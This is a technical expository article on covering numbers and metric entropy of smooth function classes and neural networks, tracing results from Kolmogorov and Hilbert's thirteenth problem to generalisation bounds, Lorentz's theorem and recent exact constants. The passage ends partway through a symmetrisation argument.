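# Finite covers of smooth function classes and the complexity of neural networks

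## What a finite cover is and why it helps a learner

A finite cover of a class of functions is a finite list of functions such that every function in the class is close to one on the list. Most classes of interest in statistics and machine learning are infinite. There are infinitely many smooth curves, for example, and infinitely many settings of a neural network's weights. But a finite list can often approximate the whole class to a fixed accuracy, and the length of the shortest such list measures how rich the class is. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Andrei Kolmogorov introduced this measure in the 1950s to study whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of other functions. Statisticians later found that the same measure arises in working out how many examples a learning method needs before its performance on them reliably indicates its performance on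 new data.

### Distances, covers and packings

Three distances are commonly used to define how "close" two functions f and g are. The largest gap is the greatest value of |f(x) − g(x)| over all inputs x. The mean-square gap is the square root of the average of (f(x) − g(x))² when x follows some probability distribution. The gap on the training inputs is calculated the same way, but the average is over only the n inputs in the training data.

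The three gaps can differ widely. Suppose f and g are equal except for a spike of height 1, and one input in a hundred falls under the spike. Their largest gap is 1, their mean-square gap is at most 0.1, and their gap on the training inputs is 0 if no training input falls under the spike. The largest gap is never smaller than the other two, so a list that covers a class in the largest gap also covers it in the other two. Schreuder (2020) gives the short proof for the training-input distance in *Bounding the expectation of the supremum of empirical processes*.

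Now fix a distance and a number ε > 0.

- An ε-cover of a class is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class lies within ε of one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover.
- The metric entropy is the logarithm of N(ε). In base 2, rounded up, it is the number of bits that suffice to name a function to accuracy ε: number the functions in the cover and write down the index of the nearest one.
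- An ε-packing is a set of functions in the class that are pairwise more than ε apart. M(ε) denotes the size of the largest one.

The constant functions with values between 0 and 1 are a simple example. At ε = 0.1, the five constants 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 form a cover, and no smaller set does. So N(0.1) = 5, and three bits are enough to specify any constant in the class to within 0.1.

Packings matter because it is hard to show directly that no short cover exists, whereas a packing is something one can exhibit. Two inequalities connect them:

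M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

To prove the left inequality, let a 2ε-packing and an ε-cover be given. If two functions in the packing were both within ε of the same function in the cover, they would be within 2ε of each other, which the definition of a packing forbids. Each function in the packing therefore needs its own function in the cover. To prove the right inequality, let a largest ε-packing be given. If some function in the class were more than ε from all of its members, adding it would give a larger packing, which is impossible. Every function in the class therefore lies within ε of a member, so the packing is itself an ε-cover. For the constant functions, M(0.2) = 5, N(0.1) = 5 and M(0.1) = 10, which satisfies both inequalities.

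A comparison of volumes gives the covering numbers of a ball, here the set of all lists of d weights with length at most R. Sutherland (2025), in *Infinite H with Covering Numbers*, a set of lecture notes, shows that for ε no larger than R

(R/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ (3R/ε)^d.

The lower bound holds because the balls of radius ε must together have at least the volume of the ball of radius R, and each has only (ε/R)^d of that volume. The upper bound comes from a largest ε-packing. The balls of radius ε/2 around its points do not overlap and all fit inside a ball of radius R + ε/2, so there are at most (2R/ε + 1)^d of them. The metric entropy of d bounded weights thus grows like d times log(1/ε), and making ε ten times smaller adds about 3.3 bits per weight.

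### Smoothness classes and networks

Few function classes can be described by a fixed list of d weights. The classical infinite-dimensional classes restrict how fast a function can change. A function f is Lipschitz with constant C if |f(x) − f(y)| is at most C times the distance between x and y, for all x and y. A smoothness class extends this restriction to derivatives. It contains all functions of d inputs whose derivatives up to order s stay below a fixed constant C in absolute value.

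The order s need not be a whole number. In Schreuder's version, called a Hölder class, s = 1.5 means that the first derivatives exist, stay below the constant, and change by at most a constant times the distance to the power 0.5. At s = 1 the class consists of bounded Lipschitz functions. Larger s means smoother functions and a smaller class. Smoothness helps because a Taylor polynomial then approximates the function well over short distances. With one input, s = 2 and C = 1, the tangent line at a point is within 0.01 of the function at a distance of 0.1, so the function's value and slope at that point are enough to approximate it nearby.

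The other classes that matter here consist of neural networks. A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of further weights, called biases. Between layers, the network applies a fixed nonlinear function to every coordinate, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (Ou and Bölcskei, 2024) describes such a class by three numbers besides d. The depth L is the number of layers, the width W is the largest number of coordinates at any stage (including the input), and B is the largest absolute value that any weight may take. A network with W = 100 and L = 5 has at most 5 × 100 × 101 = 50,500 weights.

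Ou and Bölcskei also stress the difference between a network's weights and the function they compute, since different weights may give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's outputs. A covering number counts functions, so it can be much smaller than a count of weight settings.

### Learning from a finite class

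The standard model of learning assumes an unknown probability distribution over pairs (x, y) of an input and a correct output. The learner receives n examples drawn independently from that distribution and chooses a function f from a hypothesis class. A loss, which we assume for now lies between 0 and 1, measures how badly f(x) misses y on one pair. E(f) is the average loss of f on new data, and Eₙ(f) is its average loss on the n examples. The generalisation gap of f is E(f) − Eₙ(f). The learner can observe only Eₙ(f), so we try below to bound the gap without knowing E(f).

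For one function fixed in advance this is easy. Its losses on the n examples are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean E(f), and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, in the two-sided form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, yields

probability that |E(f) − Eₙ(f)| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²).

With n = 10,000 and t = 0.03 the right-hand side is about 3 in 100 million.

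A learner, however, picks its function after seeing the examples. It chooses one that does well on them, typically the empirical risk minimiser, which has the smallest Eₙ. The losses of the chosen function are no longer independent, because the choice depended on all the examples. Suppose a million functions each answer yes-or-no questions by independent coin flips, and the learner has twenty examples. Each function has a true error rate of 50 percent, but there is about a 61 percent chance that at least one gets all twenty examples right, in which case the learner will pick such a function.

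The remedy is a uniform bound, one that holds for every function in the class at once and so for whichever one the learner picks. For a finite class of k functions it takes one more line. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so the probability that any of the k functions has a gap of t or more is at most 2k·exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

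|E(f) − Eₙ(f)| ≤ √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014 for a single function, 0.030 for a million functions and 0.040 for a trillion. Squaring the class size from a million to a trillion therefore adds one percentage point. The bound depends on the class size only through its logarithm, that is, through the number of bits needed to name a function in the class.

A uniform bound also limits how much worse the learner's function can be than the best one in the class. Let t be the bound, f̂ the empirical risk minimiser and f* the best function in the class. Then E(f̂) ≤ Eₙ(f̂) + t ≤ Eₙ(f*) + t ≤ E(f*) + 2t, where the middle step holds because f̂ has the smallest training loss. How good f* is depends on the class. *On the Mathematical Foundations of Learning* (Cucker and Smale, 2001) separates the approximation error, which remains even with the best function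 in the class, from the sample error, which comes from seeing only n examples. For a fixed n, enlarging the class typically lowers the approximation error and raises the sample error.

A computer stores every model in finitely many bits, so the bound for finite classes already applies to neural networks, but it is loose. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, calculates it for networks that occupy 100 megabytes, of which there are at most 2 to the power 800 million. To guarantee an error rate within 20 percentage points of the best such network, with a probability of only one half, the bound requires about 28 billion examples. It is loose partly because the union bound counts a separate chance of looking misleadingly good for each of two networks that differ by 0.00001 in a single weight, although their losses are almost identical.

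### From a finite class to an infinite one

A cover removes that waste, and infinite classes come within reach by the same step. Suppose that moving a prediction by some amount changes the loss by at most c times that amount. Take an ε-cover of the class in the largest gap, and apply the finite bound to the N(ε) functions in the cover. Any other function f in the class has a neighbour g in the cover whose predictions differ from those of f by at most ε at every input. The loss on each example then differs by at most cε, so E(f) differs from E(g) by at most cε, and Eₙ(f) from Eₙ(g) likewise. Replacing f by g changes the generalisation gap by at most 2cε. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, every function in the infinite class satisfies

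|E(f) − Eₙ(f)| ≤ 2cε + √( ln(2N(ε)/δ) / (2n) ).

Cucker and Smale prove a version for squared loss. If |f(x) − y| never exceeds M, rounding f to g changes the generalisation gap by at most 4M times the largest difference between f and g. They allot half of the permitted error to rounding and half to chance, so keeping every generalisation gap below t requires a cover at accuracy t/(8M). They also point out that the argument needs the largest difference, because for the training loss "nothing less would do." As the spike above shows, two functions can be close on average over all inputs and still disagree at exactly the inputs in the training data.

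We can choose the accuracy ε freely. A smaller ε reduces the rounding error but requires a larger cover, so one term of the bound shrinks while the other grows. For example, consider linear functions of ten inputs, where the input and weight vectors have length at most 1. The largest gap between two such functions is at most the distance between their weight vectors, so the covering bound for a ball applies. Let the loss be the absolute error, capped at 1, so that c = 1. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

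| ε | Size of cover, at most | Rounding term | Chance term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.200 | 0.043 | 0.243 |
| 0.01 | 6 × 10²⁴ | 0.020 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| 0.002 | 6 × 10³¹ | 0.004 | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| 0.0001 | 6 × 10⁴⁴ | 0.0002 | 0.073 | 0.073 |

The best ε is near 0.002, but almost any small value works, because the chance term less than doubles from the first row to the last while the cover grows by a factor of 10³⁰. Sutherland therefore doesn't optimise ε, but sets it proportional to 1/√n and gets a bound of order √(d·ln(n)/n). Chaining, a refinement that combines covers at many scales, removes the logarithm.

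Larger classes take more examples to learn to the same accuracy. Suppose the metric entropy, in natural logarithms, grows like (1/ε)^γ as the accuracy ε shrinks, as it does for smoothness classes with γ = d/s. Ignoring constants, the two terms balance when ε = √(ε^(−γ)/n), which gives ε = n^(−1/(2+γ)). For γ = 1 and n = 10,000 this is about 0.05, and halving it takes 8 times as many examples. For γ = 10 it is about 0.46, and halving it takes 4,096 times as many. Chaining improves these exponents too, but for large γ the number of examples still grows very quickly as ε shrinks.

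### What compactness does and does not guarantee

All of this requires a finite cover to exist. Cucker and Smale therefore assume that the hypothesis class is compact, a topological property that implies a finite ε-cover for every ε > 0. Some classes are not compact, such as the class of all continuous functions on the unit interval with values between 0 and 1. The interval has room for infinitely many non-overlapping bumps of height 1, with each narrower than the last. If each bump is treated as a separate function, the largest gap between any two of them is 1. These functions form an infinite packing, so by the inequality M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) no finite cover exists for any ε below one half. A Lipschitz condition prevents this construction. If slopes are at most C, a bump of height 1 needs a base of width at least 2/C, so at most C/2 bumps fit into the interval.

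A compact class can still be far too large to learn from. One example uses the same infinite row of bumps, but limits the height of the k-th bump, upward or downward, to 1/(1 + log₁₀ k). The class contains every function formed by choosing a height for each bump. It is compact because the height limits shrink to zero along the row, but they shrink so slowly that the first 999,999,999 are all above 0.1. Setting each of these bumps to its full height, either up or down, gives 2 to the power 999,999,999 functions, any two of which differ by more than 0.2 somewhere. The metric entropy at accuracy 0.1 is therefore at least 999,999,999 bits, and reducing the chance term alone to 0.1 would take about 35 billion examples. At accuracy 0.05 the entropy is about 10¹⁹ bits. The bounded Lipschitz functions on the interval also form a compact class, so compactness alone cannot explain why they are learnable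 from a realistic number of examples. That depends on how fast N(ε) grows as ε shrinks, which one has to work out separately for each class.

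## 1954 to 1966: counting smooth functions by approximating them

The question about compositions that led Kolmogorov to metric entropy goes back to 1900, when David Hilbert included one version of it as the thirteenth of 23 open problems. Substitutions already known by then reduce the general equation of degree seven to x⁷ + ax³ + bx² + cx + 1 = 0, so its solution is a function of three variables, a, b and c. Hilbert asked whether this function can be built by composing functions of only two variables. Such a composition is also called a superposition. For example, g(u(a, b), v(b, c)) depends on three variables, although g, u and v each take two.

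The answer depends on which functions one may use as building blocks. In 1954 Anatoli Vitushkin proved that some smooth functions of two or more variables are not superpositions of smooth functions of fewer variables. According to Finski (2026), in *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions*, Kolmogorov then simplified part of the proof by estimating the metric entropy of the function classes involved. In 1957, however, Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold proved a theorem that seems to point the other way. Every continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube has the form

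f(x₁, …, x_d) = Σ Φ_q( φ_{q,1}(x₁) + … + φ_{q,d}(x_d) ), with q running from 0 to 2d,

where all the Φ's and φ's are continuous functions of one variable. The inner functions φ are the same for every f, and only the outer functions Φ depend on f. Addition is thus the only function of two variables that one needs. This answered Hilbert's question for continuous functions. For algebraic functions, Vitushkin (2004), in *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions*, described it as still open, and called Kolmogorov's theorem the "most brilliant result" of the research that the problem had prompted.

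Counting explains why the two theorems are compatible. The explanation depends on how fast N(ε) grows for smooth functions. Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov (1959) developed a systematic theory of this growth rate in *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces*. The "capacity" in their title is the logarithm of the packing number.

### Lipschitz functions on an interval

The functions f on the interval from 0 to 1 that satisfy f(0) = 0 and are Lipschitz with constant 1 can be covered at ε = 0.1 by step functions. The grid points are 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. At each one, the step function takes the value of f rounded down to a multiple of 0.05, and it holds that value until the next grid point. Rounding loses at most 0.05, and f changes by at most 0.05 between neighboring grid points, so the step function stays within 0.1 of f.

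Since f changes by at most 0.05 between neighbouring grid points, its rounded value goes up one level, goes down one level or stays the same. With three choices at each of 20 steps, at most 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, step functions are needed to cover the class. Specifying one of them takes 32 bits. It would take 107 bits if each value could be any of the 41 levels between −1 and 1, regardless of its neighbours.

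A more careful construction gives a far smaller cover. It divides the interval into ten pieces of length 0.1 and uses continuous functions h that are 0 on the first piece and have slope +1 or −1 on each of the other nine. For a given f, h goes up on a piece if f at the end of the piece is at or above the value of h at the start, and down otherwise. If h is within 0.1 of f at the start of a piece and goes up, then f cannot get more than 0.1 above h, because f rises no faster than h. Nor can f fall more than 0.1 below h, because f must reach the starting value of h by the end of the piece. The same argument, with the directions reversed, applies when h goes down. So these 2⁹ = 512 functions form a cover.

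No smaller cover exists. If the interval is cut into nine equal pieces instead, there are 512 functions that start at 0 and have slope +1 or −1 on each piece. At the end of the first piece where any two of them differ, they are 2/9 apart, which is more than 0.2. They therefore form a packing, so by the inequality M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) every 0.1-cover has at least 512 members. The same two constructions work for any whole number 1/ε and give a metric entropy of exactly 1/ε − 1 bits. The cover with three choices per step takes about 3.2/ε bits, which grows at the right rate but has too large a constant. For most classes, proofs establish only the growth rate.

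### Smoother functions and more inputs

Replacing the constant on each piece with a Taylor polynomial extends the method to any smoothness s and any number of inputs d. *Towards Empirical Process Theory for Vector-Valued Functions* (Park and Muandet, 2022) gives the full proof and credits Kolmogorov with the idea of using piecewise polynomials. We assume here that s is a whole number and that all derivatives up to order s stay below C.

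1. Cut the unit cube into cells. Taylor's theorem provides a polynomial of degree s − 1, built from the value and derivatives of f at the centre of a cell, whose error at distance r from the centre is at most K·r^s. Here K depends on C, s and d but not on f. Cells with a side proportional to ε^(1/s) keep this error below a fixed fraction of ε, and the cube holds on the order of ε^(−d/s) such cells.
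2. At each centre, record the value of f and all its partial derivatives up to order s − 1, rounded. The polynomial multiplies a derivative of order k by the k-th power of a distance of at most about ε^(1/s). It is therefore enough to round that derivative to within a constant times ε^(1−k/s), which is coarser for higher derivatives.
3. Compare two functions with the same table of rounded numbers. Their Taylor errors together contribute at most ε/2 to the gap between them, and so do the rounding errors, if the constants in the first two steps are small enough. One function for each table that occurs is therefore an ε-cover.
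4. Count the tables.

The easy count, which is not the tightest, lets each entry of the table take any value in its range. Each entry then has at most a constant times 1/ε possible values, or about log(1/ε) bits, so the whole table needs on the order of ε^(−d/s)·log(1/ε) bits.

The logarithm appears only because the cells are treated separately. We can remove it by ordering the cells so that each one after the first has a neighbour earlier in the list. Taylor's theorem then lets us predict the derivatives at the new centre from the rounded derivatives at that neighbour. In Park and Muandet's version, the prediction is off by at most (e^d + 1)/2 rounding units, whatever the size of ε. Each entry therefore has only a fixed number of possible rounded values, as with the three choices for Lipschitz functions. The first cell still takes a multiple of log(1/ε) bits, but every other cell takes a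 constant number, so the total falls to order ε^(−d/s).

The simplest case that requires recording a slope is s = 2, d = 1 and C = 1. If the cells have width 2√ε, the tangent line at the centre of each cell is within ε/2 of f across the cell. Rounding the value to a multiple of ε/2 and the slope to a multiple of √ε/2 each add at most ε/4 to the error. Once the rounded value and slope in one cell are known, the next cell has at most 12 possible values and 10 possible slopes. That makes at most 120 combinations, or 6.9 bits per cell, for every ε.

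| Accuracy ε | Cells | Bits, cells treated separately | Bits, using the neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 70 | 42 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 1,197 | 362 |
| 0.000001 | 500 | 16,949 | 3,480 |

Making ε a hundred times smaller takes ten times as many cells here, compared with a hundred times as many for Lipschitz functions of one variable.

Park and Muandet study functions whose outputs are vectors or even functions. If each output is a smooth function of d′ variables with smoothness s′, every entry in the table takes about ε^(−d′/s′) bits, and their upper bound on the total number of bits becomes ε^(−(d/s + d′/s′)).

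### The lower bound from bumps

A packing argument shows that no scheme can improve on the exponent d/s. Let ψ be a smooth bump that has height 1 at the centre of the unit cube, vanishes near the boundary, and has all derivatives up to order s below some number A. If we divide the cube into m^d cells of side 1/m, we can place in each cell a copy of ψ that is m times narrower and has height h = (C/A)·m^(−s). Narrowing the bump multiplies its derivatives of order k by m^k. Since m^k is at most m^s for k ≤ s, the reduced height keeps all derivatives up to order s below C.

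Each bump can have a plus or a minus sign. This gives 2^(m^d) functions, all in the class because the bumps do not overlap. Any two of them have opposite signs in at least one cell, and at its centre they are 2h apart. The largest m that keeps h above ε is proportional to ε^(−1/s). With this m, the functions are more than 2ε apart, so every ε-cover has at least 2^(m^d) members. The metric entropy is therefore at least m^d bits, which is of order ε^(−d/s).

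The argument needs one more step for the mean-square gap, because two functions that differ in a single cell are close on average. A lemma from coding theory, due to Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov, gives at least 2^(m^d/8) sign patterns, any two of which differ in at least an eighth of the cells. The corresponding functions are a constant times h apart in mean square, and the exponent is unchanged.

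Together the two bounds show that the metric entropy of a smoothness class is of order

ε^(−d/s).

The result also holds when s is not a whole number, because the Hölder condition gives the same bound K·r^s on the Taylor error. Halving ε multiplies the number of bits by about 2^(d/s), so the growth rate depends only on the ratio of the number of inputs d to the smoothness s. When d is large, the number of bits grows very fast unless s is large too.

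### Why some functions are not superpositions

Kolmogorov's counting argument depends only on the exponent. Suppose the functions g, u and v in the superposition g(u(x, y), v(y, z)) have smoothness s′ of at least 1 and derivatives below C. Each of the three can be replaced by the nearest function in an ε-cover of the two-variable class. The errors in u and v change the output by at most Cε each, and the error in g adds at most ε. If the cover has N members, the N³ combinations therefore cover all such superpositions to accuracy (2C + 1)ε. The metric entropy of the superpositions is at most of order ε^(−2/s′).

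Three-variable functions with smoothness s have a metric entropy of order ε^(−3/s). If 3/s is larger than 2/s′, as it is when s = s′, there are more of these functions than the superpositions can cover, so some are not superpositions of this form. In general, functions of d variables with smoothness s cannot all be superpositions of functions of d′ variables with smoothness s′ if d/s is larger than d′/s′. This counting argument applies to one arrangement of the building blocks and one bound C at a time. But there are only countably many arrangements and whole-number bounds, and by Baire's category theorem, countably many such small sets cannot fill the class.

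The argument fails when the building blocks are merely continuous, because bounded continuous functions have no finite cover at small ε, but it still restricts the Kolmogorov–Arnold formula. The inner functions in that formula are fixed, so only the 2d + 1 outer functions depend on f. Suppose the outer functions for a whole smoothness class had Hölder smoothness α with a common bound. A cover of the outer functions would then give a cover of the class using on the order of ε^(−1/α) bits, so 1/α must be at least d/s. For Lipschitz functions of three variables, α is at most one third, so the outer functions, despite having only one variable, cannot all be as smooth as the functions they represent.

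### Lorentz's theorem

Both the Taylor proof and the Lipschitz example approximate a function with a few numbers and then round the numbers. Lorentz (1966), in *Metric entropy and approximation*, generalized this into the principle that the rate at which the approximation error falls with the number of terms determines the metric entropy.

Let φ₁, φ₂, … be a fixed sequence of functions, such as polynomials of increasing degree. Let Eₙ(f) be the distance from f to the nearest combination of the first n of them, and E₀(f) the distance from f to zero. Choose limits δ₀ ≥ δ₁ ≥ δ₂ ≥ … that shrink to zero, and take the class of functions f with Eₙ(f) ≤ δₙ for every n. Suppose that doubling n always divides δₙ by a factor between two fixed constants greater than 1. Then, up to constant factors, the metric entropy of the class at accuracy ε equals the number of terms needed to bring δₙ down to ε.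 If δₙ = n^(−s/d), that number is ε^(−d/s).

The lower bound uses the volume of a ball. The class contains every combination of the first n functions that lies within δₙ of zero, because fewer than n terms can approximate it at least as well as zero does, and n or more terms can reproduce it exactly. These combinations form an n-dimensional ball of radius δₙ. The volume bound for balls holds for any norm, so this ball contains at least (δₙ/(2ε))ⁿ functions that are pairwise more than 2ε apart. If n is the largest number for which δₙ is at least 4ε, there are at least 2ⁿ of these functions, so the metric entropy is at least n bits.

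For the upper bound, let a = s/d. The unwanted logarithm returns if we approximate f by its first n terms, with n large enough for an error of ε/2, and cover the resulting n-dimensional ball in one step. The ball has a radius of order 1, so each coefficient needs about log(1/ε) bits.

Lorentz's remedy is to split the approximation into blocks. Let P_j be the best approximation to f by the first 2^j functions, and stop at the first J for which 2^(−Ja) is at most ε/2. Then

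f = P₀ + (P₁ − P₀) + … + (P_J − P_{J−1}) + (f − P_J).

The last term, the tail, has size at most ε/2, so it doesn't need to be covered. Each block P_j − P_{j−1} has only 2^j coefficients, and its size is at most (1 + 2^a)·2^(−ja) because both approximations are close to f. If each block is covered to accuracy (ε/4)·2^(j−J), these accuracies add up to less than ε/2, so adding up the nearest member of each block's cover gives a function within ε of f.

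For the largest block, j = J, the ratio of size to accuracy is at most 2(1 + 2^a), so each coefficient takes a constant number of bits. Moving one block down makes the size up to 2^a times larger and the required accuracy twice as fine, which adds a + 1 bits per coefficient, but it also halves the number of coefficients. The sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … and 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … both equal 2, so the total is a constant times 2^J, which is of order ε^(−1/a) = ε^(−d/s). For a = 1 the constant is about 12 bits.

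This scheme applies directly to smooth functions. We cut the cube into 2^(jd) cells and use a polynomial of degree s − 1 on each. The number of coefficients n is proportional to 2^(jd), and the Taylor error is proportional to 2^(−js), hence to n^(−s/d). The coefficients on the finer cells are now predicted from the coarse cells instead of from neighbouring cells, so only small corrections need to be recorded. The advantage of Lorentz's version is that it uses no information about the class except its approximation errors.

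The doubling condition excludes analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series, because their approximation errors shrink too fast. For d complex variables, polynomials of degree k have about k^d coefficients and an error that is exponentially small in k, so reaching error ε requires k to grow like log(1/ε). Each coefficient takes about log(1/ε) bits, so the metric entropy grows like (log(1/ε))^(d+1), slower than any power of 1/ε. Kolmogorov conjectured the constant factor in this growth rate, and Konstantin Babenko and Victor Erokhin proved a version for one variable. Finski determines it for a wide range of domains in several variables by reducing the problem to polynomials and comparing volumes.

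### Entropy numbers and Carl's inequality

It is often convenient to fix the number of bits, m, and ask what accuracy they allow. The m-th entropy number ε_m of a class is the smallest radius at which 2^m balls cover it. A class has metric entropy of order ε^(−d/s) exactly when its entropy numbers are of order m^(−s/d).

Written this way, the upper half of Lorentz's theorem compares accuracy with m bits to accuracy with m coefficients. Bernd Carl proved a stronger comparison in 1981. Let d_m be the m-th width of the class, that is, the smallest worst-case error that any m-dimensional linear space of approximating functions achieves. For every a > 0 there is a constant K such that, for all n,

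max over m ≤ n of m^a·ε_m ≤ K · max over m ≤ n of m^a·d_{m−1}.

If the widths shrink like m^(−a), the entropy numbers shrink at least as fast, and the block argument proves this. The best space of dimension 2^(j−1) need not lie inside the best space of dimension 2^j, but the difference P_j − P_{j−1} still lies in a space of at most 3·2^(j−1) dimensions, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

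Carl's inequality is mostly useful for proving that approximation is hard. The bumps show that the entropy numbers of a smoothness class shrink no faster than m^(−s/d), so no family of linear spaces can approximate the whole class with an error that shrinks as a faster power of m.

The opposite inequality is false. Suppose we take infinitely many orthonormal functions, such as suitably scaled sines, and divide the k-th by log₂(k + 1). We can cover the resulting set with 2^m balls of radius 1/m in the mean-square gap by centring one ball on each of the first 2^m − 1 functions and one on zero, because all the remaining functions are within 1/m of zero. So 1,000 bits are enough to specify any function in the set to accuracy 0.001. But for any linear space of dimension n, at least one of the first 2n orthonormal functions is at a distance of 0.7 or more from the space. After the division the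 error is still at least 0.7/log₂(2n + 1), which is 0.064 for n = 1,000. A small metric entropy therefore does not guarantee that linear approximation works well.

### Sobolev and Besov classes

The smoothness classes discussed so far bound the derivatives at every point. A Sobolev class bounds only an average of the derivatives, usually the integral of their pth power, so it can include functions with a few sharp features. In 1967 Mikhail Birman and Mikhail Solomyak showed that Sobolev classes have the same exponent d/s, as long as s is large enough for the class to be compact in the chosen distance. They also used piecewise polynomials, but with smaller cells where a function varies more. Later work extended the result to Besov classes, a finer family defined by how much a function changes at each length scale. Besov classes include the Hölder classes, up to small technical differences.

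These results leave the constants open, including how they depend on the domain on which the functions live. Allard and Bölcskei (2025), in *Metric Entropy of Ellipsoids in Banach Spaces*, determine that dependence for Besov classes in the mean-square gap, taken here as an integral over the domain instead of an average. If p is at least 2, the metric entropy lies between two constants times

V^(1 − (d/s)(1/p − 1/2)) · ε^(−d/s),

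where V is the volume of the domain and the constants do not depend on the domain. For p = 2 the number of bits is simply proportional to the volume.

### Exact constants

The constant is now known for Sobolev classes with p = 2, because these classes are ellipsoids. One example is the set of functions f on the interval from 0 to 1 that vanish at both ends and for which the integral of f′(x)² is at most 1. If we write f as a sum of terms aₙ·√2·sin(πnx), the integral condition becomes Σ(πn·aₙ)² ≤ 1, so the lists of coefficients fill an infinite-dimensional ellipsoid whose n-th semi-axis is 1/(πn). The mean-square distance between two functions is the ordinary distance between their lists.

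Consider more generally an ellipsoid with semi-axes c/n^b. A volume comparison that uses only the k semi-axes longer than ε shows that N(ε) is at least the product of their lengths, each divided by ε. Since k is about (c/ε)^(1/b), Stirling's formula puts this product near e^(bk), which gives

metric entropy ≥ (b/ln 2)·(c/ε)^(1/b) bits, to leading order.

The difficulty is finding a cover that is equally small. Allard and Bölcskei point out that the standard volume argument leaves a gap of up to 4^k between its upper and lower bounds, which is of the same order as e^(bk), the quantity to be estimated. They divide the semi-axes into blocks and cover each block with an economical arrangement of balls that Claude Ambrose Rogers found in 1963, whose waste in k dimensions is only of order k^(5/2). The resulting cover matches the lower bound to leading order. Earlier work had obtained this formula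 for b of at least one half. Allard and Bölcskei prove it for every positive b, and add the next term in the expansion when the semi-axes are known precisely enough.

In the sine example, c = 1/π and b = 1, so the metric entropy is about 0.46/ε, or 46 bits at ε = 0.01. The sharpest earlier general bound, from a 1990 book by Carl and Irmtraud Stephani, determines the entropy numbers of an ellipsoid up to a factor of 6. Here it would place the metric entropy only between 46 and 275 bits.

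With more inputs the semi-axes come from the eigenvalues of the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. Weyl's law, a classical theorem, says how many eigenvalues lie below a given size. Allard and Bölcskei (2024), in *Entropy of Compact Operators with Applications to Landau-Pollak-Slepian Theory and Sobolev Spaces*, combine it with the ellipsoid formula. For functions that vanish at the boundary of a domain, with the integral of f² plus the squared first derivatives at most 1, the metric entropy is to leading order

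ω_d·V / (d·(2π)^d·ln 2) · ε^(−d),

where ω_d is the volume of the d-dimensional unit ball. With at least three inputs and a sufficiently regular boundary, they also find the next term. It is negative, of order ε^(−(d−1)), and proportional to the surface area of the domain. For a three-dimensional ball of volume 1 and ε = 0.01, the leading term is about 8,120 bits and the surface term subtracts about 690.

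They state the theorem for derivatives of any order k, but for k ≥ 2 and several inputs, the leading constant is for a slightly different norm from the stated one. The proof uses powers of the Laplacian, which for two inputs and k = 2 count the mixed second derivative twice, while the stated norm counts it once. This difference does not affect the exponent.

*Metric Entropy and Minimax Risk of Ellipsoids* (2025) relaxes the conditions on the domain by using an averaged count of the eigenvalues instead of the count itself. The averaged count has a two-term formula for any domain with a Lipschitz boundary, which can have corners. The earlier result needed a smooth boundary and a condition on the paths of billiard balls inside the domain.

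One infinite-dimensional case has an exact formula at every ε. Suppose that the n-th coefficient may take any value between −μₙ and μₙ, independently of the others, and let the distance between two points be the largest difference between their corresponding coefficients. Covering the range of the n-th coefficient then takes μₙ/ε intervals of length 2ε, rounded up, and Allard and Bölcskei show that the product of these numbers is exactly N(ε). For μₙ = 1/n and ε = 0.1, the product is 10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁵ = 19,200, or 14.2 bits. They believe this is the first exact result for an infinite-dimensional body, but the Lipschitz functions with f(0) = 0 are a simpler example. Their metric entropy is exactly 1/ε − 1 bits when 1/ε is a whole number.

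## 1967 to 1999: from covers to capacity measures and learning rates

For a class with a known metric entropy, the simplest way to bound the generalisation gap is to round every function to a single cover and apply the union bound. The result is looser than necessary, because it allows for rounding errors that all push in the worst direction. In 1967 Richard Dudley published a better method, which uses covers at many accuracies at once. He was working on Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose values follow normal distributions, and he later credited Vladimir Sudakov with the first statement and proof. Statisticians then adapted the method to generalisation gaps, and by 1999 they had also shown that for most infinite-dimensional classes the metric entropy alone determines how fast any method can learn.

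### Rademacher complexity and symmetrisation

Take n training inputs x₁, …, xₙ and toss a fair coin for each, which gives signs σ₁, …, σₙ equal to +1 or −1. The Rademacher complexity of a class F on these inputs is

R(F) = average over the coin tosses of max over f in F of (1/n)·Σ σᵢ·f(xᵢ).

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random signs. A single function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. If the functions take the values +1 and −1 and can produce every pattern of signs on the inputs, the complexity is 1, and the class can fit pure noise.

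A step called symmetrisation connects this quantity to the generalisation gap. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used a form of it around 1970, three decades before the name "Rademacher complexity" became common. Let ℓ_f(z) be the loss of f on an example z = (x, y), let L be the class of these loss functions, and let G be the largest value of E(f) − Eₙ(f) over all f in the function class.

1. Imagine a second sample z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution. E(f) is the expected average loss of f on it. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima, so the average of G is at most the average of max over f of (1/n)·Σ (ℓ_f(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_f(zᵢ)).
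2. Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ leaves this average unchanged, because both have the same distribution. The swap reverses the sign of the i-th term. We can therefore multiply each term by a random sign σᵢ.
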